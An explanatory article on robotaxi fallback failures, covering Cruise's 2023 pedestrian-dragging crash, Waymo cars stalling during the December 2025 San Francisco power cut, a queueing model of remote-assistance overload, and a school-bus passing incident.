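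A second sensor that detected 90% of trapped people would reduce p to about 0.2% when it found nobody, which is still too high. A remote worker looking at the camera images might reduce it further, and a short wait, which Koopman recommends after any detected collision, does little harm. But the calculation doesn't always favour staying put. On a level crossing, the harm from not moving could be as great as D.

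The USB-plugging arm had a similar weakness, since nothing checked its recovery policy's actions. Cruise's pull-over had a partial check from the wheel sensors, but they responded only after the car had begun dragging the pedestrian.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay stationary in such cases. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), covers 950 vehicles and identifies the collision detection subsystem as the cause. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. NHTSA said that two of the crash reports it received from Cruise also left out the dragging.

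The evidence about this crash is unusually detailed but not fully independent. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data for its analysis. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that investigated the company's response had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

In a later collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student at low speed and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries and got up and walked away, so the situation was much simpler than Cruise's, but the response followed the order Koopman recommends.

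### Waiting for an answer in the dark

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the large one.

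In a reply to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

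*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car contributed to a 40-minute delay for an ambulance, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the support for the cars and the hotline for people trying to get them moved.

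### Why enough help becomes too little

According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The calculation below uses that number and about 800 affected cars. The other figures are invented, because Waymo did not say in its reply how many requests there were or how long each one took.

Suppose each request takes two minutes, so 70 workers can answer 35 a minute. On a normal day, the fleet sends 20 requests a minute, which keeps 40 workers busy on average. If the requests are independent, the standard queueing formula puts the chance that a car has to wait for a free worker below one in 80,000.

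Then the power fails, and each of the 800 cars makes one extra request every 20 minutes of driving. That adds 40 requests a minute, for a total of 60. The queue grows by about 25 requests a minute, so after five minutes about 125 are waiting, and a new one takes about three and a half minutes to reach a worker.

The queue eventually stops growing, but only because a waiting car makes no new requests. If the workers still answer 20 requests a minute from the rest of the fleet, they have time for 15 a minute from the blackout area, which is as many as 300 moving cars would produce. The other 500 cars stand still, waiting about half an hour for each answer.

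The real disruption was much milder, but the mechanism is the same. Staffing levels based on ordinary days assume that cars need help largely independently of one another, but a power cut can make many need it at once. The penalty for requesting help, which was fixed in the CoinRun benchmark, then rises with the number of cars requesting it.

All the extra requests have the same cause, so one piece of information can resolve most of them. Waymo now has a system for marking an area as blacked out, which gives the cars this information and reduces their requests. In the example, removing three-quarters of the extra requests would bring the total down from 60 to 30 a minute, which is within the workers' capacity. Hiring enough staff to handle all 60 would be expensive, since it would take at least 120 workers. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals,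 so that staff can respond sooner.

However, shared information can lead every car in the area to make the same mistake. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions that evening, and a car that relied too heavily on the blackout marker might treat such a junction as a four-way stop.

The queue may not have been the only problem. CBS News reports that mobile phone service also failed and cut cars off from Waymo's staff, though Waymo's reply to the regulator doesn't mention this. If the service did fail, more staff would not have helped those cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that cars could also block one another. Staff may then need to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if each worker deals with one car at a time.

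### A quick answer that was wrong

Remote help can also fail when there is no queue for it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

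The car's first response was right, but it switched to a wrong one after asking for help. In the earlier model, the car should again move only if harm is unlikely enough. If hitting a child is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for the bus, one mistaken "No" can make moving the worse choice. A second worker could check such answers, but this would double the work for these requests and make queues more likely during an emergency.

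Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after earlier incidents with school buses. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Several Waymo cars also stalled that month when heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San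 Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

### The case for caution

Even so, an uncertain car should not simply keep driving. If it misjudges a dark junction, it can kill someone in a second, whereas a stationary car usually causes only delay. The power-cut incidents that San Francisco describes in detail are blockages, not collisions.

Waymo also argues that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a significantly lower rate of serious injury crashes in the company's data. By the time of the power cut, Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience, enough to compare rates of fairly common kinds of crash but not the rarest. A kind of accident that had never happened in 100 million miles could still have a true rate as high as three per 100 million miles.

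Small fleets provide much weaker evidence. The 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. One event in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads and the same definition of a crash, since drivers often don't report minor collisions. Crash rates measure the whole system, so they can't show how much of a company's safety record comes from its fallbacks. They also leave out some of the harm that fallbacks cause, such as when a stalled car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes.

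Average rates are a poor guide to rare days when many cars fail together. Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. A useful exercise would turn off the traffic lights and the phone network at the same time, then measure how long the cars take to clear a route for an ambulance.
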